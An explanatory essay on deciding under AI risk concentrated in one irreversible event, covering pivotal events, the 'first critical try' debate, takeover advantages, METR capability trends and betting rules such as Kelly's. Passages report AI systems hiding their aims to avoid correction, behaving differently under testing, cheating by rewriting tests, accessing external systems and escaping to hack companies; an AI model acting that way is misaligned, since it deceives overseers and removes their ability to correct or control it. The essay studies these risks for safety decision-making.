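# Deciding When AI Risk Is Concentrated in a Single Unpredictable Event

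## What it means for risk to hang on one event

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make many decisions about systems whose abilities they cannot fully foresee, such as whether to start training a new model, let their own staff use it, or sell it. The harm from getting most of these decisions wrong would be bearable. Some AI safety researchers worry that one wrong decision could do harm from which nobody would recover, for instance if training produced a system able to escape human control. Much of the danger in AI development would then lie in a single event whose timing and severity nobody can predict. A decision-maker can estimate the odds of that event and use the estimate to decide how much to risk, or reduce how much depends on the event.

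### Pivotal events

A *pivotal event* is an irreversible event that settles most of what a decision-maker can still win or lose. It also determines how much control the decision-maker keeps over later choices.

The share of the stake that depends on an event is the expected value of what follows if it goes well, minus the expected value if it goes badly, divided by the gap between the best and worst outcomes still possible. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), describes a card game to which this ratio can be applied. Someone deals cards until an ace ends the game. A red ace stands for a superintelligent AI that turns out well, and a black ace for one that turns out badly. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance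 of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. If the ace decides everything, the ratio is 0.8 for the first card and 0.01 for the second.

Alignment researchers once used "pivotal event" for both good and bad turning points. According to Arbital, they later limited "pivotal" to the good ones because they lacked a precise word for actions that win. The older, neutral sense suits a decision-maker who does not yet know whether the event will be good or bad.

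Irreversibility and loss of control often occur together, but not always. A company that spends its savings on a failed product cannot get the money back, but it can still decide what to do next. *Ruin* is a loss after which the decision-maker can make no further choices. Two space probes in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* help to distinguish the marks. In November 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update meant to spare its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and the engineers never regained contact. The mistake was irreversible and destroyed the engineers' means of correcting mistakes. But the lander had already worked on the surface for six years and delivered most of its value. The Mars Observer, an $813 million mission, lost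 contact three days before it was due to enter orbit, with nearly all its scientific value still to come. For the people who had staked careers on the mission, that event had all three marks. Humanity could still build another probe, so whether an event is pivotal depends on whose stake is being considered.

The definition doesn't specify how likely failure is. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) gives the example of a sip from a new bottle of water, which is in a sense a one-off test of whether the bottle contains deadly poison. The drinker could not learn from failure but has no reason to worry, because poison is so unlikely.

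### Whether, when and how bad

An event can be unpredictable in three ways: whether it will happen, when, and how bad it will be. It may be unpredictable in some of these ways but not others, as when a small drug company is waiting for one trial result. The Californian company Rezolute had only one drug in its pipeline, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. In December 2025 the drug failed a late-stage trial. Patients on the high dose had about 45% fewer episodes, but patients on a placebo had 40% fewer, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shares closed at $10.94 the day before the news and opened at $1.23 after it, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Rezolute stock crashes after sole pipeline candidate fails Phase III*.

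Investors in such a company know roughly when the result will come, because the trial protocol sets the length of treatment. They also know the worst case, since a share cannot fall below zero. They don't know whether the drug works. With a dangerous AI system, the timing, the worst case and the outcome could all be unknown at once, and learning one does not reveal the others. For example, a good estimate of how likely a system is to be unsafe does not show when emergency staff should be ready or how much of the damage anyone could repair.

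Rezolute survived its setback and went on to run its other trial, so the setback was not quite a pivotal event for the company. In November 2026 it announced that the same drug had met that trial's main goal in patients whose tumours cause low blood sugar (Rezolute, 2026). Thirteen of the 16 patients had responded, and nine would have been enough. For a shareholder who had bought with borrowed money and gone bankrupt in December, this success would have come too late.

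The size of the loss also depended on how few other products the company had. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort and colleagues, 2022) covers 13,807 trial results at 379 listed US companies. The type of company affected the share-price reaction more than the disease or the phase of the trial did. Over the day of the news and the day after, shares in early-stage biotechnology companies moved about 11 percentage points more than shares in large pharmaceutical companies, other features of the trial being equal. A large company faces the same sort of event but already has many products on the market. The two types of company differ in their *exposure*, meaning how much a decision-maker stands to lose if a given event goes badly.

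### Risks that resemble it

Harm can also accumulate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive hypothesis, on which an abrupt large-scale event causes human extinction or permanent decline, with an accumulative one, on which smaller disruptions from AI wear down institutions, markets and trust until some trigger brings about a collapse. Accumulating harm ends in an event too, which makes the two easy to confuse. But if a society has become so fragile that a modest shock topples it, the next shock would probably have done the same. The trigger settles little, because the erosion before it has already settled most of the outcome. (Which picture fits AI better is in dispute.)

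Ordinary tail risk is the chance of an unusually large loss from a process that keeps producing outcomes. After its worst hurricane year, for example, an insurer pays the claims, raises its premiums and continues operating. A pivotal event may be just as unlikely, but it may make continuing impossible.

Event risk in finance is a closer comparison. *Dynamic Asset Allocation With Event Risk* (Liu, Longstaff and Pan, 2002) models an investor who holds an asset whose price sometimes jumps, and it treats the timing and size of the jumps as separate random quantities. When prices move smoothly, the investor can adjust the portfolio after every small change. A jump changes the investor's wealth before any adjustment is possible, so the only protection is to limit the position beforehand. If the worst possible jump is a fall by a fraction *L*, the investor must keep the holding below 1/*L* times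 total wealth. If the price can at worst halve, the investor can hold just under twice their wealth in the asset by borrowing the difference. If the price can fall to zero, the investor should never borrow to buy the asset.

As long as the jump is possible, only its worst size determines this limit. The jump's probability affects how much the investor holds within the limit, but not the limit itself. The result depends on Liu and colleagues' explicit assumption that the investor treats zero wealth as infinitely bad.

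Market jumps recur, however, so the three economists could fit their model to historical US data. An investor who stays within the limit also still has money to reinvest after a crash. The first AI system able to seize control would have no track record, and it would expose billions of people to a risk they never chose to take.

### Training runs, internal use and public release

A *training run* is one continuous computation that produces or improves an AI model by making small, repeated adjustments to the numbers that determine the model's output. Training has two main phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text and code. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards outputs that score well, which makes similar outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, which is increasingly the source of gains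 in ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international expert assessment of AI risks. A model's abilities can therefore change after pretraining, and a later run can make a harmless model dangerous.

Timing matters to decision-makers because a pivotal event could happen before any customer has used the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that the most advanced systems often go into *internal use*, meaning use inside the company that built them, before *public release*, which makes them available to customers or to anyone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research itself, with little outside oversight. Legal duties mostly begin at external release, according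 to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). But the wording of the law may reach further. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, covers more than 20 legal texts and finds that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

One such event could be a training run that carries a model past a dangerous level of ability. Developers set *capability thresholds*, levels at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. A developer can delete a model that is still under its control, so crossing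 a threshold is not irreversible in itself. It becomes pivotal if the model escapes or someone steals it.

The first use of a system able to take control fits the definition better. Carlsmith describes the point at which an AI would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity. From then on, the limits on what the AI can do no longer help keep people safe, and their safety depends on what it chooses to do. He adds that this point might arrive without anyone knowing.

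The remaining candidate is the start of AI building better AI largely unaided. People could in principle interrupt this process while they still controlled the computers. The start would matter because each generation might arrive before people could finish examining the last, so deciding to let the process begin would in effect settle many later decisions.

### Handicapping the event or reducing exposure

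*Handicapping*, a word from horse racing, means estimating the odds of an event and deciding how much to stake based on that estimate. An AI company handicaps when it tests a model, estimates the chance of catastrophe and goes ahead because the estimate is low enough. The quality of the decision then depends on the quality of the estimate.

The other responses reduce exposure. A developer can wait until it knows more, proceed in stages with a chance to stop at each, or diversify by spreading its stakes over things that do not all fail together. Governments can prepare society to absorb a failure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* favours this kind of resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would do great harm if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies. Like the limit on the investor's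 position, reducing exposure requires less forecasting, but someone still has to judge how bad the worst case is and how serious the downsides of the precautions are.

### A running example

A developer must decide whether to go ahead with a project. The project is worth +100 if the system is safe and −1,000 if it is unsafe. Not proceeding is worth 0. The chance that the system is unsafe is *p*.

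The developer can also run a test first. The delay from testing counts as a loss of 10, whatever the result. The test clears 90% of safe systems and wrongly clears 20% of unsafe ones. Wrongly clearing unsafe systems is a real concern because some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes.

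| Course of action | If the system is safe | If the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Do not proceed | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead without the test | +100 | −1,000 |
| Test, then go ahead only if cleared | 90% chance of +90, 10% chance of −10 | 20% chance of −1,010, 80% chance of −10 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real system. They roughly capture what makes the problem hard: a good outcome worth having, a bad outcome ten times as large, and a test that helps but gives both false positives and false negatives.

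### The same danger in one event or in ten

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of ruin, and ruin means a loss of 1,000. If all the risk falls on one event, the expected loss is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. If the risk is instead spread over ten steps, each with the same chance *h* of ruin for a project that has survived so far, the total stays at 10% when 1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.10, which makes *h* about 1.05%. The expected loss is still 100. Someone who considers only expected loss, and does not care when the loss comes, has no reason to prefer either arrangement.

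But there is time between the steps to fix faults. Suppose the first five steps reveal some faults, none of them fatal, and fixing them halves the chance of ruin at each of the remaining five. The total chance of ruin then drops to about 7.6% and the expected loss to about 76. With a single event, people would discover those faults only after the loss, if at all.

The total risk falls only because of the repair. If each step passes without incident until one is fatal, and the developer knew *h* from the start, the developer learns nothing from surviving and the total remains 10%. Useful steps fail in ways that people can see and survive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such step from that year. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused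 access, used the failures to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Yudkowsky argues against taking much comfort from such episodes. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times but gets only one attempt at being a company, and in his view it is a fallacy to infer that a whole undertaking is recoverable because many errors within it are. Carlsmith, who is less categorical, points out that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they had practised at lower stakes in conditions close enough to the real ones. He attributes much of the worry about AI to the possibility that no such practice exists, for example because a system would work against attempts to discover its motives while it was still weak. A developer of such a system could pass five steps, fix the problems it found and believe that *h* had halved when it had not changed.

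## Will there be a single decisive moment in AI development?

Practice at lower stakes helps only if it resembles the real event. According to the best-known argument that AI development is heading for an event nobody can practise for, alignment must succeed on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky gave the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs as follows:

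1. Some AI will be able to disempower humanity.
2. If it does so, nobody gets to correct the mistake.
3. Evidence from weaker AIs does not carry over reliably to that one.
4. Everyone's safety therefore rests on one step that nobody can test beforehand.

### The case for the premises

An AI could disempower humanity only if AI progress continued past human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's position, gives the precedent of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI would need to be that far ahead in everything. His examples of dangerous AIs include one that could get online without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers.

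This problem differs from ordinary hard engineering because failure is final. Yudkowsky thinks that if people could go back four years after each catastrophe and try again, they would work out good methods within about a century.

Most of the dispute concerns evidence from weaker AIs. Developers can train and correct an AI only while its mistakes are survivable, so the good behaviour it learns then has to persist once it has options it never had in training. Yudkowsky expects some faults to appear only in very capable systems. The most troublesome is an AI behaving well to avoid correction, because its good behaviour would then be poor evidence of good aims. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

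Many things would also change at once. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the book's website, argues that researchers can learn all sorts of details about weak AIs, but that many critical differences will separate AIs weak enough to study safely from the first ones strong enough to be a point of no return. Suppose there are 20 such differences and developers have a 95% chance of handling each. If these chances are independent, developers have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of handling all 20. To reach 90% overall, they would need about 99.5% on each.

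But the chances may not be independent. If success on all 20 differences depends only on whether the AI keeps following instructions in unfamiliar situations, a method that handles one will probably handle the rest, and the overall chance could be close to 95%. Counting the differences doesn't show whether the chances are independent.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* makes the first premise more precise. A *decisive strategic advantage* is, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Carlsmith distinguishes four types by who holds the advantage and how they would have to act.

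| Type | Who could disempower humanity | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to every single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents that are able to act together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and block their means of coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents that all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Very hard, since blocking coordination is not enough |
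| Long-term correlation | Several agents that all seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next |

A single agent can consist of many running programs. Roughly, Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world, so a million such copies could together hold a unilateral advantage.

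Each type of advantage first exists at some moment, and Carlsmith is willing to call each of those moments a critical try, though they are not equally decisive. With a unilateral advantage, the outcome depends on whether one agent chooses to act, which is the situation Yudkowsky describes. With a coordination advantage, a catastrophe requires all the agents involved to join in. Carlsmith thinks this type is harder to avoid, because the obvious way to restrain one superintelligent agent is to use others. A company might need a superintelligent defender against a superintelligent hacker, and the two together could be unstoppable.

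The danger from correlated rebellions depends most on the length of the period within which they must occur for humanity to lose. The danger is slight if every agent must rebel at the same instant, and it grows as the period lengthens because looser coincidences become enough. A war, or seeing another agent rebel, could give many agents a reason to act at once. Over a long period, however, people have time to respond. If one agent escapes and another escapes in a different country six months later, people may have regained control before the second escape. A long-term correlation advantage therefore fits the idea of a single critical try least well, since it is closest to a series of correctable failures.

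### Replies to the argument

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and found that its thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

Carlsmith thinks it isn't obvious that any single AI will ever be able to take over, and that people should work to prevent this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that before any AI can easily overpower humanity, somewhat weaker AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research.

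Few people dispute that an AI takeover would be final. Christiano himself considers an abrupt AI coup, with little opportunity to resist, quite possible. But failures short of a takeover are not final, and people can learn from them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how agents that got loose inside OpenAI in 2026 then hacked other companies. Humanity was still able to respond.

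Christiano agrees that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but he denies that experiments and failures before then teach nothing about alignment. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates these two claims. He argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures, including deliberate deception, and study them in advance. Developers also don't need to train a weak AI and then trust it after a sudden leap in intelligence, because they can keep training it as its abilities grow.

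Christiano is optimistic about the science but pessimistic about institutions. In his view, companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder. A developer might not try to learn what it needs to know, even if it has the means to.

Others hope that AI itself will help. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length, objects that the book skips from current models to strong superintelligence. In his view, people should ask whether they can align an AI slightly weaker than themselves, then whether they and that AI can align the next one, and so on. In such a chain, no AI has to align one much smarter than itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how one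 link might work. Developers who can trust an AI with research tasks that take a human expert 12 months could ask it to build an AI they can trust with 24-month tasks. Several copies of the first AI could together grade the second one's work, or the first AI could collect forecasting questions from the past and score the second on them, withholding the answers.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would be too smart and dangerous to trust. One commenter on the essay adds that people train these systems with imperfect grading, and that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Automatic checks can catch a model that rewrites its own tests, but nobody has an equally good check on whether a research result makes the next AI safer or just harder to supervise.

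The two sides seem to me to be disagreeing less about the later links than about the first.

A gradual process in which each AI helps align the next looks plausible if developers can get one research AI whose good behaviour is real, but if that AI is already deceiving them, each later AI will inherit the problem.

Even a step that nobody can test may be safe. Carlsmith imagines a scientist who gives an experiment near a supervolcano a 10% chance of setting off an eruption that kills everyone. Every way of doing the experiment may be harmless, or none may be, and in either case the scientist's skill makes no difference. AI could be similar if ordinary training doesn't tend to produce deceptive systems. The developer's *p* in the running example would then express ignorance about a settled fact. A test could reduce that ignorance, but more careful execution wouldn't change the danger.

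### Sudden ability, sudden danger and the last chance to correct

Arguments about gradual progress often run together three claims:

- AI ability will jump.
- The danger from AI will jump.
- The chance to correct errors will end at one point.

A sudden jump in ability, a sudden jump in danger, and a point after which people can no longer correct AIs can each occur without the others. AI ability in Go jumped without putting anyone in danger. Danger can jump while ability stays the same, for instance if a company gives an unchanged model control of its servers. Yudkowsky and Soares state that their argument does not depend on whether progress is fast or slow, because even gradual progress has to cross from AIs that people can correct to AIs that they cannot.

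A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* compares a decisive moment in AI development to the space shuttle Challenger disaster. Rubber seals in a booster rocket got too cold before launch and let hot gas escape. Temperature changes gradually, but a seal either holds the gas in or lets it out.

The seal has a failure point that engineers could look for. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that AIs may not have one, because a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, and that probability may rise with each new AI. A single event can still end the chance to correct the problem. Suppose a developer builds seven misaligned models, one after another, and each tries once to take over. The odds of success start at 1 to 16 and double with each model, and nobody manages to fix the misalignment after a failed attempt.

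| Model | Chance that its attempt succeeds | Chance that this is the model that ends human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% |
| 4 | 33% | 22% |
| 5 | 50% | 22% |
| 6 | 67% | 15% |
| 7 | 80% | 6% |

If ruin counts as a loss of 1,000, as in the running example, the expected loss from an attempt rises from 59 to 800 but never more than doubles in a single step. Although neither ability nor danger jumps, there is a 98.5% chance that one of the seven models ends human control, and even the most likely models each have only a 22% chance of being the one that does.

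Gradual change can still greatly reduce the risk. If every failed attempt to take control gives developers a 50% chance of permanently fixing the fault, the total chance of losing control falls from 98.5% to about 20%. The optimists' case therefore depends on misaligned models making attempts that fail. If models waited until they were more likely to succeed than fail, the first attempt would come from model 6, with a 67% chance of success. Developers would have seen the first five models behave well and found no fault to fix.

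Christiano partly answers this by arguing that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so training should weed out any AI that hides its abilities. But an AI can show its abilities while hiding its aims. Christiano accepts that at some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training, because performing well preserves their influence. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could succeed at going rogue "dangerous inputs". However much obedience developers observe on safe inputs, they still have to infer how the AI would act on dangerous ones.

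### How smooth progress has been

Much of the recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that length means how long a human expert takes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve relating its success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

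Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and the growth has sped up. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. At the faster pace, they grow about sevenfold in a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

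In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found no very large jumps in AI capabilities in 2025, although companies had by then completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. But a smooth trend across many models still leaves gaps between consecutive models. If a developer releases models six months apart and time horizons double every 131 days, each model's horizon is about 2.6 times its predecessor's.

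Whether progress looks smooth can also depend on which models the observer can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Public models alone could suggest a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and an unchanged pace otherwise, but Mowshowitz argues that the data show a general acceleration when the company's unreleased models are included. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

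The doubling partly fits Christiano's forecast that AI would improve itself gradually, by doing research much as people do. He also expected that AIs able to double the pace of AI research would greatly speed up alignment research, but METR's estimate concerns capabilities. Gradual improvement could still be fast. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

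The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. (One possible bias, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, remains untested and could affect the doubling time too.)

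Time horizons measured on test tasks may also overstate what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Models' judgement also lags. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

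This evidence is much more useful for judging whether AI ability will jump than for judging when people will lose the chance to correct errors, which also depends on an AI's goals, the access people have given it and the quality of their defences. Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would be enough for a takeover. Time horizon also averages over different skills. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If a takeover required one particular skill, a model could acquire it while its average stayed on trend.

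## Betting on estimated odds

Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to take over, but a developer with a new system still has to decide whether to go ahead. Those who favour handicapping point out that either decision implies a judgement about the odds. In the running example, where a safe system is worth +100 and an unsafe one −1,000, a developer who goes ahead is acting as if the danger is small enough to justify the risk, even if nobody has put a number on it. If the developer states an estimate openly, critics can at least correct it.

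The estimated odds will be rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is just one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger did so without large statistical trials.

### The break-even probability

If *p* is the chance that the system is unsafe, going ahead without the test has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. The *break-even probability* is the chance of catastrophe at which going ahead and not going ahead have equal expected value. Here it is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. At *p* = 5%, going ahead is worth +45, and at *p* = 10% it is worth −10.

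Small errors in estimating *p* do little harm near the break-even point. A developer who believes *p* is 8% when it is really 10% goes ahead and has an expected loss of only 10. If *p* is really 30%, the same decision has an expected loss of 230.

More generally, the break-even probability is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the bad outcome were −10,000 instead of −1,000, the break-even probability would fall to about 1%. A handicapper has to estimate the size of the catastrophe as well as its probability, and a critic can push the break-even point towards zero by alleging a bigger catastrophe. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that this hardly arises for AI, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider someone who worries that dropping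 a pencil might destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two expected losses cancel out.

### How much to stake

The break-even probability separates good bets from bad ones, but it doesn't determine how much to stake on a good one. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule for gamblers who can bet repeatedly and reinvest their winnings. The *Kelly rule* gives the fraction *f* of their wealth to stake each time:

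*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

Here, unlike in the running example, *p* is the chance of winning, and *b* is the net odds, the profit per unit staked if the bet wins. At even money *b* is 1, so a gambler with a 60% chance of winning should stake 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%, of their bankroll.

The formula maximises the average logarithm of wealth after a bet, *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*), and so the long-run growth rate. A gambler who maximised expected wealth would stake everything every time. After ten bets, each with a 60% chance of winning, their expected wealth would be 6.2 times their starting wealth, but they would have a 99.4% chance of having lost it all. A gambler who stakes 20% each time and wins six of the ten bets ends up 22% richer. With the same results, staking 40% leaves the gambler about 2% poorer, even though every bet was favourable.

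Rearranging the formula gives 1 − *f* = (1 − *p*)(1 + 1/*b*). The gambler stakes everything only if winning is certain, and otherwise holds back a larger fraction of wealth than the chance of losing. This is because the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Liu and colleagues' investor avoided total loss for the same reason.

The developer in the running example risks 1,000 to win 100, so *b* is 0.1. If the system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of winning is 95% and the rule gives a stake of 0.95 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.45, or 45% of the developer's wealth. The recommended stake falls to zero at the break-even probability, a 9.1% chance that the system is unsafe.

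But a developer cannot build 45% of a system, so suppose it must stake the whole 1,000 or nothing. Going ahead raises the average logarithm of wealth if the developer's total wealth is 2,000 and lowers it if the total is 1,200, although the expected value is +45 in both cases. If the 1,000 is everything the developer has, maximizing the average logarithm rules out going ahead if there is any chance of ruin, even one in a billion. That is too strict to be much help, since it would rule out almost anything that could conceivably end in ruin. The usual argument for the rule also depends on a long series of bets, but a pivotal event happens only once.

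### Judging a forecaster on one event

Racegoers can check a tipster's estimates against hundreds of results. The estimates are *calibrated* if horses given a 10% chance win about one race in ten.

A single event provides very little evidence about calibration. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that a system is unsafe, another gives 10%, and the system turns out to be safe. The first forecaster thought this result 95% likely and the second 90%, so it favours the first by only 1.06 to 1. It would take, on average, more than a hundred comparable, independent events for the evidence to favour the better forecaster by ten to one.

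Forecasters can build a track record only on proxies, such as when a model will reach a certain test score. Success on these is some evidence of good judgement, but predicting what a model will be able to do is a different skill from predicting what it will do once nobody can stop it.

Past survival is also a poor guide to the odds. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, physicists considered whether its collisions could produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They were reassured that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues describe a flaw in this argument that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. Observers can only live on planets that have survived, so they would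 see much the same evidence in a dangerous universe as in a safe one. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk calculation gives the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues add the chance that it is not:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, ¬A means that it is flawed, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's overall estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term,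 which covers the case where the report is flawed.

The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One of the Brookhaven safety analyses took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

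A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but when that figure is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own paper as well. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the estimate still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

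*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same difficulty about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. At an Oxford conference, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Independent arguments can shrink the second term. Mangano had written a safety analysis of the collider with Steven Giddings that contained three, each covering for a failure of the one before:

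1. Any black holes the collider made would quickly decay.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown charged ones to be harmless.
3. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

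Ord and colleagues thought this much stronger than any one of the arguments alone, but still wanted more work before the collider started.

For moderate probabilities, the correction usually matters less unless a flaw is fairly likely. Flaws may well be that likely in AI safety arguments, which are new and which few people have tested. Suppose a developer's safety argument puts *p* at 1%, and a flawed argument would mean a 50% chance that the system is unsafe. With a 10% chance of a flaw, *p* rises to 5.9% and going ahead is worth +35, while with a 20% chance, *p* rises to 10.8% and going ahead is worth −19. The decision changes when the chance of a flaw passes about one in six, and refining the 1% estimate would barely change that threshold.

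### Two calculations about bombs

Physicists in the American atomic bomb programme calculated the odds of a catastrophe before running the experiment. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set off a chain reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, studied the problem and found such a reaction extremely unlikely. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the physicists still could not call ignition impossible when they tested the first bomb in July 1945, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. But in a 1991 interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had been completely certain that ignition was impossible.

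In 1946 Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in detail in a report. A fire in the atmosphere can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They compared the two rates over a range of temperatures, choosing the more dangerous value wherever they were unsure, and found that the air always lost energy faster than fusion released it. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates and found them lower than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

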